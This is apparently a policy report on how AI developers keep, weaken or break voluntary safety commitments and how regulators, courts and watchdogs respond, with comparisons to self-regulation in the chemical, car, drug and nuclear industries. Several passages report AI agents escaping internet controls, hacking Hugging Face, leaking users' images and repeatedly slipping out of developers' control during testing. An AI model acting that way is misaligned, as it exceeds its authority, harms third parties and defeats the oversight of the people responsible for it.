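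Karnofsky denies that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a table like this one. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If B would rather race than have both companies pause, A can't persuade it to pause by offering to do the same, and only a government could stop them both. That is a good argument against an unconditional pledge. It also suggests that Anthropic will seldom have to act on its promise to match safe competitors. Karnofsky expects little benefit or harm from the company's commitments about rivals.

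Advance notice matters because other people plan around a promise. A government might put off legislation because A has said it will stop at the danger point. If A withdraws only when it gets there, the government has no time to act, whereas a year's notice would let the government write a rule for both companies and give B a chance to offer a joint pause.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before any pause was required, which gave governments and rivals some time to respond. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a much worse signal to other companies. But Anthropic released version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Although some people had seen private previews, the public had no chance to object beforehand. Version 2.2 had required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.0 lets it publish them "prior to or on" the effective date.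 A government relying on Anthropic's remaining promises may therefore not learn of the next change until it is in force.

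## What happened to developers after alleged breaches

Many alleged breaches happened before regulators could punish them under any law written for AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. By then the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were at least a year old. There are now several ways to pursue an alleged breach, and most of the legal action over safety promises has been against OpenAI.

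| Route | What starts it | Who decides | Maximum penalty | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A suit by California's attorney general | A state court | $1 million per violation | No suit |
| State consumer protection law | A suit by a state's attorney general | A state court | $2,500 per violation in California, $10,000 in Florida, plus court orders and repayment | At least eleven states have sued OpenAI; no judgment |
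| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | An FTC investigation | The FTC or a federal court | Usually no fine for a first offence; over $50,000 for each violation of a later order | Subpoenas; no charges |
| EU AI Act | An inquiry by the EU AI Office | The European Commission, subject to appeal | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine on a model developer |
| Private lawsuit | A person who claims harm | A judge or jury | No general limit | Many pending cases |
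| Letter from a legislator | Any member of Congress | Nobody | None | Partial answers |

### SB 53 and the price of a violation

Only California's attorney general can sue a developer under SB 53 for breaking its own safety framework. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, over GPT-5.3-Codex in February and, as Forlini reported, over the missing risk tiers in September. Ten months after the first accusation, there is no public record of a suit under the law.

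SB 53 also requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to their framework. Zhu found no published account of xAI's June revision, so xAI may have violated this requirement too.

The maximum penalty is small for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Over the quarter's 92 days, that is about $128,000 a minute:

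$1,000,000 ÷ $128,000 per minute ≈ 8 minutes of revenue

A company of that size could pay the maximum fine for all three releases that lacked risk tiers with less than half an hour's revenue. A court's finding that a company had broken its own safety policy could cost far more than the fine, because other plaintiffs could cite the finding.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, also has gaps in what developers must report. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A loss of control generally must cause death or bodily injury to meet that threshold. The law separately requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the state could still sue if OpenAI broke its framework.

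### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

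In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its internal policies. OpenAI also allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

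OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, but those incidents do not make OpenAI's assurances accurate.

These laws let Bonta argue that OpenAI misled people without first settling what its framework required. The penalty is harder to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. Vinyas (2026) puts it at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on LessWrong. Each entity would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users as a violation.

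California also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from unfair competition and fix the practices that endanger the public. Such an order could affect OpenAI more than a fine. But one reader replied to Vinyas that the case would probably move too slowly to matter unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

Bonta may have another source of leverage. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. One commitment was that an internal committee would review each model's safety and security. OpenAI can revise its Preparedness Framework on its own, but it cannot do the same with commitments of this kind.

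### Other states and private plaintiffs

The Florida Attorney General's Office filed the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit has ten counts and also names Sam Altman personally (PPC Land, 2026). Texas has also sued, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

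The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. As evidence that the company's concern for safety was a pretense, the states cite its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research.

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's pledge of computing power, but in a lawsuit the states can demand internal records and question staff under oath. If the states can show that OpenAI used the pledge to give a misleading impression of safety, they may not need to prove exactly how much computing power it had to provide by a given date.

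Private plaintiffs usually have to show an injury. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits against OpenAI on 14 October, adding to a dozen earlier ones, and a California court is handling many of them together. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's products harmed them, and broken safety promises help show that the company was careless or knew of the danger. Someone whose only complaint was a late system card would have a much weaker case.

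Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is a poor test of whether the public can enforce a promise. Musk sued as a donor and co-founder over what OpenAI's leaders had told him about its non-profit mission. Someone who read a safety framework on a website has no such relationship with the company. The case has still helped outsiders by producing Mira Murati's sworn testimony about the internal safety board.

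### The Federal Trade Commission

On 30 September 2026, one day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation had begun that summer, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to the consultant Brinsa in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026). In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

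The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

A false statement about existing safeguards fits the FTC's deception rule better than a broken promise. If a company tells business customers that its agents run in an isolated environment, the FTC can check whether they do. If it sincerely promises to publish a report and later changes its mind, the promise may not have been deceptive when it was made. The company is more exposed if it keeps advertising a policy it has stopped following. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to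 consumers, few of whom read safety frameworks.

Unfairness may be easier to argue when users were harmed directly. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Some of the images were still public when Axios reported the story.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest formal powers. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that matched Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue for four quarters would take in $68 billion. A fine of 3% of that revenue could reach about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

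These powers enforce the AI Act, not a company's own promises. Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to Meta. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, including all three models in the 2025 reporting disputes.

The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so the lack of a known fine is weak evidence about how strict it will be.

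### Letters from Congress

On 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and 28 other members of Congress sent Altman 23 questions about the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, with a deadline of 24 August (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). In the two questions directly about OpenAI's promises, the members asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework and what it was doing about the misalignment safeguards it had not applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

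OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred the members to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports by other companies, and a review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Those documents answered some questions about the timeline and scale of the attack. They showed, for instance, that agents had first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity twice before the attack.

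Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" and listed what was still missing, including:

- the models' classification, who had decided it and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place
- how often models had reached the internet or exceeded their authority
- whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency
- whether it would stop pursuing AI that improves itself until it had adequate guardrails.

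Casar asked for full answers by 15 September. The question about classification matters most because the answer could show whether OpenAI's duty to halt at Critical took effect in July.

On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI seven more questions, with a deadline of 24 September. He asked, among other things, whether OpenAI had limited what METR and Redwood could examine, why it had released Astra after finding it harder to monitor, and whether it had rejected any recommendation from its board's safety committee. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly to Blumenthal or to Casar's second letter. It disclosed the leaked images the day after Blumenthal's deadline, but nothing shows that his letter prompted the disclosure.

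The senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 had also received general assurances. Individual members of Congress can't compel an answer, though a committee can issue a subpoena. Bonta obtained a count of incidents through a state investigation, and it was higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly. But he accuses OpenAI of responding to subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

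### Staff, press, customers and investors

OpenAI lost a senior safety researcher when Jan Leike resigned, and he soon joined Anthropic. His resignation also let the public hear from a named insider about the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power. But when people resign over a broken promise, the company loses some of the staff most likely to insist that it keep future ones. California alleges that OpenAI also discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

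Press coverage has often brought changes faster than the law, at least when the fix was easy. Meta deleted its rules on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Anthropic restored the White House commitments to its website after the Midas Project noticed their removal. Coverage achieved less when keeping a promise would have slowed releases. OpenAI promised more testing time after The Washington Post's story about GPT-4o, but within a year testers were complaining that they had only days.

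Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, yet its revenue that summer was twelve times its level a year earlier. Some customers may have objected, but any loss was small compared with the demand for better models.

The effect on investors is harder to measure because many other things affect a developer's value. Anthropic has said the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). That gives investors a reason to care about safety claims, but it doesn't show that any developer has found it harder to raise money after breaking a promise.

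### Alleged breaches with no known consequence

Apart from criticism and requests for information, the following cases had no known consequence for the developer:

- the six Seoul signatories that had published no safety framework by December 2025
- xAI's late framework, its late report on Grok 4, and its release of a coding model that exceeded its own limit on lying
- Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its disputed evaluation of Deep Think
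- OpenAI's missing system card for GPT-4.1, its release of GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards, its missing risk tiers and its partial halt in August 2026
- the gaps in Mistral's and Civitai's child safety measures.

Some of these allegations are disputed, and a regulator may be investigating them privately. The cases that reached court mostly involve an injured person, a hacked company or a claim that a product was safe. Missing documents and ignored thresholds alone have rarely led to court cases, even when the breach was easy to prove. When xAI exceeded its own limit, for example, no one could identify a victim.

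### Whether enforcement teaches companies to promise less

Because precise promises are the easiest to enforce, punishing broken ones may encourage companies to make vague promises, or none.

Some of the evidence fits this worry. Anthropic kept its most detailed commitments out of the document it wrote to comply with SB 53. xAI replaced its numerical limit with general language after the law took effect. OpenAI's risk tiers exposed it to an accusation that a vaguer framework would have avoided, and its lawyers may advise against such tiers next time. According to Brinsa, the FTC also plans to ask METR for information. This could make developers more cautious about what they show outside evaluators.

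Companies were already weakening their promises before anyone could fine them. OpenAI dropped most of its tests of fine-tuned models in April 2025, and Google DeepMind removed a numerical value from one of its thresholds that September. Competition and the cost of compliance explain those changes at least as well as fear of penalties does. A possible fine equal to eight minutes of revenue gives a company little reason to rewrite its safety policy, although the consumer protection suits could cost much more.

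The threat of enforcement also did not stop OpenAI from making specific promises after the Hugging Face attack. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, with state and federal investigations under way, it published more definite rules on stopping dangerous training runs. It may have wanted to look responsible in court, or to see its rivals bound by the same rules.

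The risk depends on what the law requires of a company that promises nothing. A rule against deception penalises misleading statements, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by saying less. SB 53 limits this only a little, because large developers must publish a framework but can make it undemanding. The EU's code goes further because it sets a standard for how much time outside testers get, and that standard still applies if a signatory removes the commitment from its own policy.

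## How voluntary codes in other industries were kept

Other industries made voluntary promises decades before AI developers did, and researchers have had time to measure the results. Some of the best data come from American chemical plants, because they must report their toxic releases by law whether or not their owners have made a voluntary promise.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, six codes that all its members had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. Companies assessed their own progress each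 year, and through the 1990s the association expelled no member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and judged each plant against others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large cuts while improving less than non-members.

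This comparison is hard to interpret because companies choose whether to join, so part of the gap between members and non-members comes from who joined. This problem is known as self-selection. A company that already plans to clean up loses little by joining, so members can look good even if the code does nothing. Members can also look bad despite a code that helps them a little, because companies with old, dirty plants may join to get help or deflect criticism.

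King and Lenox also ran a test based on companies that joined or left the programme during the period. In that test the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had switched, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Their study is therefore better evidence that the programme did little good than that it did harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly, using 3,278 plants and data up to 2001. They looked for facts that made a company more likely to join but should not affect pollution at the plant they were studying. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less, but that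 pressure does not directly clean up its plant in Louisiana. The method would fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant too.

Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to nearly four years of reductions. The earlier version of the study, which used a smaller sample and a different measure, found increases of 7–9% in only some of its calculations. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

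Signing a voluntary code could make pollution worse if it protects companies from the consequences of polluting. King and Lenox suggest that a member accused of negligence can point to the code, and that outsiders may put less pressure on companies that have signed one. However, they measured only toxic releases, and members may have done better on other parts of the codes, such as preventing accidents.

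The pollution results apply to an earlier version of the programme, which did not have certification. The industry told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). In 2005 it made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

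### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary scheme that asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988, according to EPA's *The 33/50 Program*. Each company chose its own contribution. The pledges were not legally enforceable, and companies were "free to renege", according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

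The country met the 1992 goal a year early and apparently the 1995 goal too. But GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by Congress's audit office, found that companies outside the programme accounted for 26% of the reductions, and that 40% of the reductions came before the programme existed.

These two shares may overlap. If they overlap completely, participants made 60% of the cuts after the programme began. If they do not overlap at all, the figure is 34%:

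100% − 40% − 26% = 34%

Even that remainder includes cuts that participants would have made anyway. Economists still disagree about how much such schemes achieve. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite two studies that found voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and several that found them ineffective or counterproductive.

### Carmakers' carbon dioxide target

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in Europe to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations accepted the same target for 2009. Emissions were measured by an official test, and the EU monitored the results. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the outcome.

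| Carmakers | Due | Target (g/km) | Result (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 2008 | 140 | 152.3 |
| Japanese | 2009 | 140 | 142.6 |
| Korean | 2009 | 140 | 141.8 |

All three associations missed the target, though the Japanese and Korean makers came close. Those makers also had an extra year, during which the financial crisis pushed buyers towards smaller cars. The target was an average for each association, so no single company had clearly broken its commitment.

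According to *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, it was fairly clear by 2006 that the European makers would miss their target, and this prompted the EU to legislate. The Commission announced its plan in February 2007, and the law followed in 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, which applied to 65% of new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015.

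The European makers' average fell by about 1.6 grams a year between 2000 and 2006, then by almost 5 grams a year between 2006 and 2009. The approaching law probably explains some of this, but there was no comparison group. Transport & Environment also credits record oil prices and new car taxes, and the Commission mentions the recession. The voluntary target still made it easier for the EU to show that the industry was behind.

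### Climate targets due in 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set themselves targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the company had not disclosed the outcome by 2021.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% |
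| Missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Some of the companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones. But where Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from reported emissions, 63.2% of the disappeared targets would have been misses. If that rate held for all 320, the true share of misses would be about 28%, more than three times the reported figure. AI developers have also removed commitments without saying so, so counting only admitted failures gives too low a number in both industries.

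The press reported only three of the 88 misses, by FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three companies had already admitted the miss in their sustainability reports, so journalists apparently found none on their own. Only about a third of the companies with available reports admitted theirs. Jiang and colleagues point out that the public may therefore punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it.

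Jiang and colleagues then compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, before and after the deadline. They found no significant difference in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. However, the companies' ratings and media coverage had improved when they first announced their targets.

In countries that required environmental disclosure, companies met fewer targets, mainly because more of the targets disappeared. Companies there may have felt more pressure to succeed and found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. This somewhat supports the worry that AI developers will respond to enforcement by promising less. The study does not show whether setting a target reduces emissions, because it did not compare companies that set targets with companies that did not.

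### Medicines advertising and online disinformation

Drug companies in Britain and Sweden write their own rules for advertising medicines, and bodies set up by the industry enforce them. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) counted the breaches those bodies found between 2004 and 2012.

| | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
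| Cases considered serious | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from the body's own monitoring | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Average yearly charges | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

Britain and Sweden each averaged more than one breach a week, and seven companies committed more than ten serious breaches each. The charges came to about €51 per million euros of sales in Britain and €140 in Sweden, so they are unlikely to have deterred companies.

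These figures can't show whether advertising would have been worse without the codes, because the study had no comparison group. They also depend on how hard anyone looked for breaches. Both bodies had a duty to check advertising themselves, but the British one opened only two cases that way in nine years, although it settled some others informally. In Sweden, rulings against companies fell by 23% over the period, but the amount of advertising that companies submitted for checking fell by 41%, so rulings against companies per item submitted rose by about 30%.

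The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is harder to assess. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the companies that signed it in 2018, promising steps such as closing fake accounts and making political advertising more transparent. The companies reported on their own progress, and so many of the largest platforms joined that few similar ones remained for comparison. Twitter left in 2023. As with the carmakers, the EU went beyond voluntary promises, tying the code to its Digital Services Act in 2025. Following the code can now help a platform show that it is obeying the law.

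### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest case for self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US government commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how it works.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20 people, some of them borrowed from other utilities, spends two weeks studying data from the site and two weeks there in person, then writes up and reviews its findings. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. The chief executive of a site with a 4 has to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. INPO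 last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

Poor grades from INPO can also raise insurance premiums, because the industry's collective insurer takes them into account, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO has no legal power over its members, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does, and INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also inspects plants itself, and its resident inspectors have to read INPO's reports, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains.

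Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Government regulation and reactor technology also changed after 1979 and may account for some of the improvement.

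INPO's methods also have drawbacks. It keeps its reports from the public, which probably makes inspectors and managers more candid. But GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. INPO's success can also weaken the regulator it depends on. Nieh has justified plans for fewer NRC inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers.

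### What separates INPO from the weaker codes

Responsible Care also relied on peer pressure among executives, so peer pressure alone can't explain INPO's success. Nuclear executives receive grades from INPO inspectors who have visited their plants, whereas the chemical companies assessed themselves. The carmakers had a precise target and official monitoring but no penalty for missing the target. The drug companies faced only tiny penalties.

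Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, draws similar lessons in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He argues that effective programmes have impartial evaluation and an outside force that can discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation. Many also use third parties to check compliance. The list is sensible but depends heavily on INPO, a single success that nobody can test against a comparison group.

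| Condition | INPO | AI commitments, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that the member does not write alone | Shared objectives for all plants | Partly met: the EU code sets some common standards, but developers write their own thresholds |
| Regular outside inspection | Every site, every two years | Partly met: outside groups test some models, often briefly and on the developer's terms; the White House accord's auditors are not due until 31 December |
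| A real cost for failing | Grades before peers, higher premiums, shutdown | Mostly unmet: many alleged breaches have had no known consequence |
| A regulator behind the code | The NRC licenses and inspects plants | Partly met: the EU can fine developers and restrict models, but SB 53's fines are small |
| Members who suffer from each other's failures | One accident can set back the whole industry | Uncertain: a scandal could hurt all developers or send customers to a rival |

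It helps that there are only a few leading AI developers, as there are only a few nuclear utilities. INPO dealt with 26 utilities when the Deepwater Horizon commission described it, and six companies signed the White House accord. But the utilities use similar technology and, because of government regulation, compete less than most companies, so they can lend each other inspectors and share what they learn. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that oil companies would find this harder because their techniques vary more and they worry about trade secrets. AI developers probably have the same worry about letting a competitor's staff examine an unreleased model.

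A nuclear plant runs for decades, so an inspector who finds a fault can come back in two years to see whether the operator has fixed it, whereas an AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

Cautious AI developers may be more likely to sign safety commitments, which makes it harder to tell whether signing made their models safer. This self-selection does not affect checks on whether a developer published a safety framework on time. King and Lenox needed yearly figures from both members and non-members to answer the safety question for the chemical industry, and they had those figures only because the government required every large plant to report. AI has no comparable public record of how much risk each developer's models create.

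## What the record can show about self-regulation

Most of the evidence on AI developers' promises consists of cases in which someone noticed a problem. These cases can show that a company broke a particular promise, but not how often developers break promises, because that also depends on how many they kept.

### From a list to a rate

A breach rate compares the broken promises with all those that a company could have been caught breaking:

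Breach rate = promises broken ÷ promises that fell due and that outsiders can check

Suppose that 100 promises fell due in one year, outsiders could check 60 of them, and a watchdog published a list of 12 breaches.

| Step | Calculation | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the list by all promises due | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Leave out the 40 promises nobody can check | 12 ÷ 60 | 20% |
| Remove 3 entries that repeat a breach already listed | 9 ÷ 60 | 15% |
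| Add 6 checkable breaches that nobody had noticed | 15 ÷ 60 | 25% |
| Assume companies kept all 40 uncheckable promises | 15 ÷ 100 | 15% |
| Assume companies broke all 40 | 55 ÷ 100 | 55% |

The same conduct can produce a failure rate anywhere from 12% to 55%, depending on the counting method. How uncheckable promises are counted makes the biggest difference, and more investigation would not make them checkable. Double counting is also easy. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell under three separate pledges, so anyone who counts it as three failures also has to count three promises in the denominator.

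A breach rate can be calculated for a few promises. All twenty Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework, and by December 2025 six had published nothing close to one, a breach rate of 30%. All eleven child safety signatories kept their promise to report on their progress, a breach rate of 0%. Promises to publish something are the easiest kind to check, so neither rate is good evidence of how often developers break promises to test or secure their models.

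### Which breaches come to light

A company that publishes more gives its critics more evidence. The public knows about Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 because Anthropic disclosed it, and the Midas Project based its case over GPT-5.3-Codex largely on OpenAI's own system card. DeepSeek has no safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so critics cannot accuse it of breaching one.

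Vague wording also protects companies, because it makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they kept their word. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Some of this vagueness is avoidable, because a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

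Kept promises also attract little attention. Few journalists write a story when a company publishes its system card on launch day.

Several of the groups that track promises, including the Midas Project, PauseAI and ControlAI, are campaigning for stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to work by "creating reputational pressure". These aims affect which companies and promises the groups look into, and a list compiled by people looking for failures will contain mostly failures. The aims have less effect on the facts the groups report, since readers can usually check the documents they cite.

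Companies control most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that their official reports are truthful, and that it cannot assess how much they invest in protecting model weights. The true breach rate could therefore be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

### Scoring the White House signatories

Researchers can avoid relying on publicised failures by starting from the promises companies made. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the fifteen companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and for Apple, which joined in July 2024.

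Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. They then searched for evidence in documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the search found no such documents. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The team blames many of the disagreements on the commitments' ambiguous wording.

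The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance data | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
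| Security of model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the security of model weights. (The paper's detailed table gives an average of 23%, because it awards Palantir full marks where the 17% figure counts it as a zero.)

The 92% for watermarking is misleading. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks anyway. Those eight companies received 32 points, four each, for a duty they never had. Their detailed results add up to 256 points out of 480, or 53.3%, and leaving out the automatic points lowers this to 50%:

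(256 − 32) ÷ (480 − 32) = 50%

Except for public reporting, the companies had promised to do things, not to publish proof that they had done them, so an average of 52% does not mean that they broke the other 48% of their promises. A company may guard its weights well and say little about it, partly because describing the defences could help a thief. The 17% is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check this promise at most companies, but weak evidence that their security is poor.

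A company could also score a point without keeping its promise well. Meta scored a point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The scoring credited such steps even if a company's other conduct contradicted them. Eight months after the cut-off date, Reuters revealed internal rules that let Meta's chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.

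A zero for public reporting comes closer to a breach than a zero for any other commitment, because publication is what the companies promised. Only five of the sixteen companies had published safety evaluations that satisfied Wang and colleagues: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the others may not have had a report due, since that depends on which text a company signed and what it released afterwards. Unlike the July 2023 text, the version for the September signatories covered models more powerful than the company's own best one.

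The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Membership may encourage good practice, but most members are also large developers with the staff to document what they do and business models that suit the commitments.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role in the industry and require public progress reports, for instance after six months. They praise the web page where Anthropic matches each commitment to its actions. The White House commitments temporarily disappeared from that page in March 2025.

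### The weakening of pause pledges

In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute. No company scored above a C+. The institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause if a model approached a danger threshold. A reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the commitment in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

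The grades depend on the judgement of reviewers, who weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out exactly why one company scored higher than another. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. That might excuse Mistral from some safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the company has no safety framework.

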